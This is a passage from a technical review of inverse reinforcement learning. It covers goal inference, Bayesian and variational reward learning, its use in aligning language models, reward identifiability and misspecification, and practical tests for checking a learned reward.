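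Eysenbach and colleagues use this to train agents on many tasks at once. An attempt at one task may be a good example of another, so they relabel stored trajectories with tasks drawn from the posterior. In the joint KL, the task is z and the old label is the guess. Relabelling removes the error of the guess, so the joint KL falls by exactly the average divergence between the old labels and the posterior. If the reward is minus infinity unless the trajectory ends at the goal, the posterior puts all its probability on the place where the agent ended up. The established trick of relabelling a robot's trajectory as if its goal had been wherever it arrived is therefore a special case of this method.

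Averaging exp(R) over a batch of stored trajectories gives an estimate of each Z(ψ). The average omits importance weights, which makes the stored trajectories the reference distribution. A trajectory therefore counts in favour of a task when it scores well on that task compared with the agent's past behaviour.

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) avoids computing Z. Before it sees any demonstration, the agent practises in a simulator, choosing states it has rarely visited as goals and learning a policy that reaches each goal while keeping its actions varied. A second network learns to predict the goal from the trajectory by maximising the average of ln g(goal|τ) over the agent's own attempts. This minimises the prediction error measured as KL(p_θ(z|x) ‖ g(z|x)) rather than KL(g(z|x) ‖ p_θ(z|x)). Computing the latter requires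 the probability of a trajectory under each goal, which contains Z, whereas minimising the former requires only samples. A trajectory typical of many goals appears in attempts at all of them, so the network learns not to treat it as strong evidence for any one.

Given a single demonstration, the agent infers the goal and runs the policy it has already learned for that goal. Wantlin and colleagues contrast this with a method that infers rewards from how often the demonstrator visits each state. Suppose a demonstrator wants to move from state 1 to state 2, and each attempt succeeds half the time. With γ = 0.5, the demonstrator spends two thirds of the discounted time in state 1. The visit-based method therefore gives state 1 the higher reward, and the resulting policy never leaves state 1.

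In simulations of a four-legged ant, a reaching arm and a pushing arm, goal inference imitated demonstrations better than two earlier methods that also practise in advance. The comparison may favour it, since the demonstrators were policies trained with the same kind of contrastive learning. It also did better at imitating an ant running, jumping or flipping, behaviours that are not naturally goals, after the researchers added the body's position and velocity to the description of a goal. The proof that it infers the right goal assumes that the practice policies are optimal and that the demonstrator's reward belongs to the family the agent practised on.

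### Treating the reward as latent

An observer can treat the reward itself as latent and assign probabilities to different rewards. This is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a prior p(θ), which gives the probability of each reward before any demonstrations, and computes the posterior, which gives its probability afterwards:

p(θ|data) = p(data|θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(data|θ′) p(θ′) dθ′

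If θ is equally likely beforehand to be 0, 0.5, 1 or 2, then after ten mornings of complete data from the three routes the probabilities are 7, 39, 49 and 5 per cent. There is still a 7 per cent chance that the driver is indifferent to distance (θ = 0), which the maximum likelihood estimate of 0.834 doesn't show.

Each of the ten trips contributes a factor of 1/Z(θ) to the likelihood. Without those factors, θ = 0 would have a probability of 99.9 per cent. With four candidates the integral is a short sum, but a realistic reward has many parameters, and Z(θ) must be computed at every point of the integral. Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable, because one intractable sum is inside another.

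Markov chain Monte Carlo normally avoids computing the outer integral. It proposes random moves from one candidate θ to another θ′, and accepts or rejects each move according to the ratio of their posterior probabilities. The outer integral cancels in that ratio, but the factor Z(θ)/Z(θ′) remains.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the Bayesian approach, modelling each choice of action separately. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(αQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α expresses confidence in the demonstrator. Normalising over a few actions is easy, but computing Q* requires solving a planning problem for every candidate reward. The paper's sampler, PolicyWalk, changes the reward in small steps and updates the previous optimal policy at each one, since a small change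 in reward usually requires only a small correction to the policy.

However, their formula for the posterior treats the normaliser of the action probabilities as a constant, although it depends on the reward. As written, the formula makes a reward more probable whenever it raises the value of the demonstrated actions, even if it raises the value of every other action equally. With a uniform prior, the most probable reward would then be the maximum allowed in every state, and a constant reward can't explain why the demonstrator chose some actions over others. Later work keeps the normaliser.

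Ramachandran and Amir state that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards close to zero. This turns Ng and Russell's rule of thumb into an explicit assumption that another analyst can replace. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that planning for the posterior mean reward gives the best expected result over the whole posterior, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward.

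### A variational shortcut and its cost

PolicyWalk has to plan again whenever a new reward changes the best policy. With neural networks, a single round of planning can take hours, and a sampler needs thousands. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore fit an approximate posterior g(R) by maximising a lower bound:

ln p(data) ≥ E_g[ln p(data|R)] − KL(g(R) ‖ p(R))

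The gap between the two sides is KL(g(R) ‖ p(R|data)), which is again the error of a guess, this time about the reward. In their method, AVRIL, a network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian for the reward in each state. But the bound averages the likelihood over many rewards, each with its own Q-values. Chan and van der Schaar replace all of these with one Q-network and maximise, summing over the recorded steps,

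ln π_Q(a|s) − KL(g(R|s,a) ‖ p(R)) + λ ln g(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′) | s,a)

The first term alone is behavioural cloning. The second keeps the rewards close to the prior. The third requires the reward implied by the Q-values to be plausible under g, and λ sets how strictly. Training needs no inner loop. It also needs no access to the environment, which suits work with medical records, where researchers cannot test partly trained policies on patients.

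Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that using one Q-function for a whole distribution of rewards is "theoretically suspect". Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on 100 random eight-by-eight grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. They compared AVRIL with two methods that represent uncertainty about the Q-values. One is ValueWalk, a recent sampler that draws Q-values and solves the Bellman equation for the rewards, much as IQ-Learn does, so it doesn't have to plan for each candidate reward function. The other is their own QVIRL, which also computes rewards from Q-values but fits a Gaussian distribution to the Q-values instead of sampling them. The value of the next state is the maximum of its Q-values, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it with a Gaussian.

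The table shows how often a 90 per cent interval contained the true reward of a state. It also shows the return of a policy planned for the mean reward, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal.

| Method | True reward inside the interval | Return |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22.2 |

AVRIL's intervals are far too narrow, even with the λ that worked best on ten other grids. Its posterior reverts to the prior if λ is too low and shrinks towards a single point if λ is too high. The demonstrators behaved exactly as the likelihood assumes, so the good results for the other two methods show that they approximate the posterior well. If a person's mistakes followed a different pattern, even the exact posterior could concentrate on the wrong reward.

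QVIRL can also handle problems too large for sampling. Learning from screen images and 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 on the video game Pong and 701 on Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, which gives no measure of uncertainty, scored 20.0 and 740.

Bajgar and colleagues also used the uncertainty to plan for the worst tenth of the rewards in the posterior instead of the mean. With QVIRL, this raised the return under those rewards only from 49.0 to 49.7 and lowered the return under the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9. Using the uncertainty to choose which demonstration to request next worked better. On the grids, QVIRL's choices were nearly as useful as ValueWalk's, and on LunarLander they clearly beat random requests. With AVRIL, progress stopped after about ten requests.

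### Language models

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applies AVRIL's objective to text. Its method, Approximated Variational Alignment, extends a language model to output a Q-value for each possible next token, along with the mean and standard deviation of a reward for the text so far. The model therefore learns a reward at every token instead of one for the whole response. A second version learns from pairs of responses, raising the likelihood of the one people chose and lowering that of the one they rejected.

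Cai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on demonstrations from GPT-4 models and compared its responses with those of models trained in other ways, including DPO, a standard method that trains directly on preference pairs. For the comparison on demonstrations, they built these pairs using Sun and van der Schaar's approach.

| Comparison | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, against supervised fine-tuning | 58.1% | 7.2% | 34.7% |
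| General instructions, against DPO | 57.2% | 6.9% | 35.9% |
| Mathematics, against supervised fine-tuning | 47.0% | 9.7% | 43.3% |
| Mathematics, against DPO | 44.3% | 11.4% | 44.3% |

The gain on general instructions is clear, but the method only matched DPO in mathematics. With human preference data, it led DPO by about one percentage point on each of three tasks, and on two of them more than 70 per cent of comparisons were ties.

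Cai and colleagues also report that a reward model trained only on the chosen responses ranked pairs about as accurately as one trained on both chosen and rejected responses. However, the table may contain a copying error, because in five of six columns the model's scores match, to two decimal places, those of a variant that also used the rejected responses.

The experiments do not test whether the standard deviations are accurate, and the reinforcement learning step uses only the mean reward. A low standard deviation from this method is weak evidence that the reward is right, given how narrow AVRIL's intervals were on small grids.

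## Checking whether the learned reward is the right one

A divergence near zero means the learned reward predicts the demonstrator's behaviour well. Other rewards may predict it equally well, and some would lead a planner to do the opposite of what the demonstrator wants once conditions change.

Suppose a driver decides each day whether to spend the next day in town A or town B. A day in B is worth 1 and a day in A is worth 0, whatever the driver does next. With γ = 0.5 and a noise scale of 1, the soft Bellman equations give V(A) = 1.948 and V(B) = 2.948. Choosing B is therefore worth 0.5 × (2.948 − 1.948) = 0.5 more than choosing A, so the driver chooses B 62 per cent of the time. We now add the shaping term γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward, with h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 4.

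| Choice | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| B to A | 1 | −4 | −3 |

The shaped reward adds reward for entering B and subtracts reward for being there. V(A) stays the same and V(B) falls by 4, to −1.052. From A, crossing is worth 2 − 0.526 = 1.474 and staying is worth 0.974. From B, staying is worth −1.526 and leaving is worth −2.026. In both towns, choosing B is worth 0.5 more than choosing A, so the driver still chooses B 62 per cent of the time, and no amount of data from these two towns can distinguish the two rewards. In general, shaping lowers Q(s,a) and V(s) by the same h(s), which leaves the action probability exp(Q − V) unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the corresponding result for optimal policies in 1999.

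The scale of the reward is also unknown, because doubling both the reward and the noise leaves behaviour unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an observer who assumes the wrong noise level therefore recovers the right reward multiplied by a constant. The constant cancels in ratios, so an analyst can still estimate how much a driver would pay to save a minute. Tran and colleagues add that this estimate is valid only if no omitted factor varies with time or cost. The assumed noise level matters more in Bayesian methods, because the prior fixes a plausible scale for the reward. Bajgar and colleagues varied the assumed level on small grids and found that assuming slightly too much noise seemed safer than assuming too little.

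### What perfect data leave open

GenPQR relies on the fact that every reward explaining the same behaviour is ln π(a|s) plus shaping terms. Cao and colleagues prove this for known dynamics, with ln π(a|s) multiplied by the noise level. They also show that the free function of the state in the shaping terms is the reward's soft value function. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, so n numbers remain free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward can also take any value where the demonstrator never goes.

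An analyst can narrow the set with assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards that are mostly zero or have a simple matrix structure. In the example, the original reward has two non-zero entries, so choosing the reward with the fewest excludes the shaped reward, which has three, but not a reward that gives 1 for moving to B and −1 for leaving, which also has two. Knowing that the reward depends only on the town would resolve the remaining ambiguity here, because these dynamics satisfy the condition for state-only rewards in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*.

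More evidence can also narrow down the reward. Cao and colleagues show that adding a second demonstrator with the same reward, but a different discount factor or sufficiently different dynamics, determines the reward up to a constant. A second driver with γ = 0.9 would choose B 71 per cent of the time under the original reward and 33 per cent under the shaped one. About ten days of choices would then give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right reward. With γ = 0.51, the figures would be 62.5 and 61.5 per cent, and reaching the same odds would take about 16,000 days. Cao and colleagues note more generally that even when the equations for the reward have a unique solution, they can amplify small errors in the estimated policies.

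A deadline can replace the second demonstrator. On the last day, a driver with the original reward has no reason to prefer either town, while one with the shaped reward chooses B 88 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations with a deadline identify a reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows the final payoff, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied visits.

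A second environment sometimes adds no information about the reward. Under the test in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identification fails if shaping the reward with one function in the old environment and another in the new one produces the same altered reward. A planner may not need full identification, though. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 proof that linearly independent transition tables across environments guarantee transfer even when the reward is not fully identified. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that guarantees that assume exact policies may not hold for policies estimated from demonstrations.

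### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

So far we have assumed that the observer's model of the demonstrator is correct. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before even unlimited data give the wrong reward. They use a lenient standard, which requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and a strict standard, which requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

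| Assumed demonstrator | Departures that keep the optimal policies | Departures that keep the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None | None; the ranking may be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann, with values that assume optimal behaviour afterwards | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | A class with no simple description | A wrong noise level |

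None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics under either standard. In the example, an observer who assumes γ = 0.5 treats the two rewards as equivalent. But if the driver's discount factor is actually 0.9, B is better under one reward and A is better under the other.

This is a worst case. If the true discount factor were 0.51, h(B) would have to exceed 51 to reverse the preference, and few methods would select such a strange reward. An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the town also avoids the reversal. If this observer assumes γ = 0.5 and sees a driver with γ = 0.9 choose B 71 per cent of the time, they infer that a day in B is worth 1.8 instead of 1, which still gives the right ranking. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards can remove such counterexamples, but the true reward has to satisfy the restriction.

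A later paper by Skalse and Abate, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the size of the error. It proves that for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can completely reverse the inferred ranking. In the example of the two towns, the driver chooses B 50.1 per cent of the time if a day there is worth 0.01, and 49.9 per cent if it is worth −0.01, so an error of 0.2 percentage points can reverse the inferred preference. This is harmless if the driver really is almost indifferent. But a driver with strong preferences and very noisy choices produces the same percentages, and a planner that optimised a reward with the wrong sign would then do real damage.

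Worst-case proofs don't show how often the learned reward is wrong. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates people with known biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time, and computes exact posteriors over 64 candidate rewards in small random environments. Treating a biased person as merely noisy, as the Boltzmann model does, could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In a grid example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. Under the Boltzmann model, this behaviour implies that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger one.

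Missing observations can also distort the learned reward. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a doctor may act on something the medical data omit, which makes a good decision look like a mistake. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal.

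### Why simplicity does not settle it

Demonstrations alone can't determine both the reward and the demonstrator's biases, which limits attempts to infer the two together instead of relying on fixed assumptions about rationality, which may be risky. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour a planner. The data show only the policy, and for any reward, some planner produces that policy. Observing more environments doesn't necessarily help.

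An obvious response is to choose the simplest pair of planner and reward, where simplicity means the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. For a commuter who usually saves time but has some biases, these pairs all fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| The commuter's real planner, biases included | Minus the minutes spent |
| Ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy | Zero |
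| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 otherwise |
| The real planner, applied to the reward with its sign reversed | Plus the minutes spent |

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy. The three middle pairs contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. The last pair describes a commuter who wants to waste time but is systematically bad at it. It is the first pair with two minus signs added, so its program is about as long as the first's.

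Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the real pair is longer than the degenerate ones, because it must quantify every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this step as a conjecture, and program length also depends on the programming language. The sign reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture. In any language where negation takes little code, it alone prevents simplicity from separating what people want from what they want to avoid.

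### Replies

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inference is hopeless. People routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from behaviour alone. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) builds in some of these assumptions. It allows only two sources of error, false beliefs and one form of inconsistency over time, and infers both together with the preferences. A few actions often fit several explanations, but the model captures the range of explanations that people offer.

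The assumptions may not have to be exact. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often gave much better inferences than the Boltzmann model. A bias can even make the reward easier to infer if it is modelled correctly. In a simulated merging task with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which reward they had. Watching drivers who planned three steps ahead was about as informative as ruling out half the candidates. Learning the planner from data has gone less well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Shah and colleagues had significant practical difficulties when they tried it in 2019.

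*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a better guarantee for a milder error. If the demonstrator acts in every environment as if pursuing a reward close to the true one, the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour. A slightly mistaken expert meets this condition, but someone whose mistakes vary between environments may not.

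Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the behavioural model. The analyst states how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible return, and the method keeps every reward that satisfies all these limits. This set of feasible rewards can only shrink as the analyst adds demonstrators. The limits are the kind of assumption about rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, because they rule out a sign-reversed reward under which the demonstrators would be doing very badly. A constant reward is always feasible, so the method selects the reward that puts the widest gap between the demonstrators and a poor baseline policy.

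In the main experiment, demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy's return falls short of the best return under the learned reward, so lower is better.

| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

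Maximum entropy treats the common detours as evidence of what the demonstrators like, and adding more demonstrators with the same fault doesn't correct this error. The measure is lenient, because a constant reward would score a perfect zero. A second experiment avoids this weakness by having a 1.5-billion-parameter language model learn to score answers from five demonstrators, who each knew one of five arithmetic tools. It scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy and 50 per cent for a constant score.

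These demonstrators were artificial. When the demonstrators are real people, the analyst rarely knows the limits, and a limit that is too strict excludes the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data.

### Five tests, in order

The easiest test is to measure the likelihood of held-out demonstrations. Holding out all demonstrations from some people or places is more informative than holding out random demonstrations, which may closely resemble the training data. If a policy cloned from the same training data predicts the held-out demonstrations better, the reward lacks a feature or the model of the demonstrator is wrong. The test cannot distinguish between rewards that imply the same policy, and estimating the normalising constant Z from samples can overstate the likelihood.

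The next check is to freeze the reward, discard the policy and train a new one from scratch. This shows whether the reward specifies the task on its own or relied on the policy trained alongside it, as in Finn and colleagues' almond-pouring experiment. When the true reward is known, the inverse learning error measures how much value the new policy loses. A poor result may come from the training algorithm, so it helps to run the same algorithm on a reward that is known to work. A good result doesn't prove that the reward is right. With the seven-step drivers, Chan and colleagues recovered reward weights with a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to the true ones, yet the resulting trajectory earned a normalised return of 0.856.

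Changing the dynamics can reveal shaping. Suppose the road from A to B is now blocked nine days in ten, and the shaped reward gives 2 for setting out from A even if the driver gets nowhere. A planner with γ = 0.5 keeps setting out, and when it reaches B, it goes straight back to A because further attempts are worth more than staying. With the original reward, it would stay in B. If the program stores rewards by starting point and destination, a failed attempt gets no reward and the shaping cancels under any dynamics, so only a different discount factor reveals the problem.

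Fu and colleagues ran a test of this type with a disabled ant, and Diwan and colleagues ran one with a headwind. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models can guarantee transfer to arbitrary new dynamics or discount factors, so success under one change is weak evidence of success under others. Changing only the starting points is an even weaker test. With unlimited data, a reward that gives the right optimal policies in one environment gives them for every starting point in that environment, so a failure mostly points to gaps in the demonstrations.

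Measuring the distance between two rewards avoids training a policy, but the obvious measure misleads. Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC. It considers every reward that differs from the given one only by shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. It picks the smallest of these, scales it to length 1, and takes half the distance between the two results. A distance of 0 means the same ranking of policies, and 1 means the opposite ranking. For the two towns:

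| Compared with the original reward | Plain distance | STARC, γ = 0.5 | STARC, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | 4.90 | 0 | 1 |
| Original with its sign reversed | 2.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Original multiplied by ten | 12.73 | 0 | 0 |

Plain distance puts the sign-reversed reward closest, although it is the worst of the three at γ = 0.5. STARC corrects this, but its result holds only for the dynamics and discount factor supplied. EPIC, an earlier measure from Gleave and colleagues (2021), also removes the effects of shaping and scale, but it averages over a chosen distribution of states and actions instead of using the dynamics. Both measures need a second reward for comparison. When nobody knows the true reward, an analyst can compare rewards from separate training runs. A large distance means that at least one of them is wrong, but they may be close only because they share the same mistake.

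The last test is to optimise the reward much harder than the demonstrators did. In the earlier obstacle example, forward KL produced a reward with a single peak on the obstacle, and 38 per cent of trips drawn from the model hit it. Multiplying that reward by 4 raises the share to 68 per cent, multiplying it by 16 raises it to 95 per cent, and a perfect optimiser hits the obstacle every time. The analyst should increase the optimisation in stages and have someone judge the behaviour without seeing the learned reward. If the reward rises while the judged quality falls, the reward is wrong in places the demonstrations don't cover. This test finds only faults that the optimiser reaches and the judge recognises, and it misses shaping unless the environment or the discount factor also changes.

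| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned policy predicts held-out behaviour better | A missing feature or a wrong model of the demonstrator | Add features, or fit a model with a specific bias |
| A skilled demonstrator seems to make mistakes in particular situations | The recording omits something they could see | Ask what they knew, or find the smallest change that would explain the choice |
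| The original policy works but a retrained one fails | The reward is right only near the demonstrations, or training failed | Run the same algorithm on a reward known to work |
| The retrained policy fails when the dynamics change | The reward contains shaping from the old environment | Restrict the reward to states, or collect demonstrations in a second environment |
| Separate runs fit equally well but give distant rewards | The data do not identify the reward | Observe a different discount factor, a deadline or new dynamics |
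| More demonstrators do not improve the reward | They share a fault that the model treats as a preference | State limits on their suboptimality and compute the feasible set |
| The learned reward rises while judged quality falls | The reward is wrong outside the data | Add the planner's trajectories to the samples, refit and repeat |
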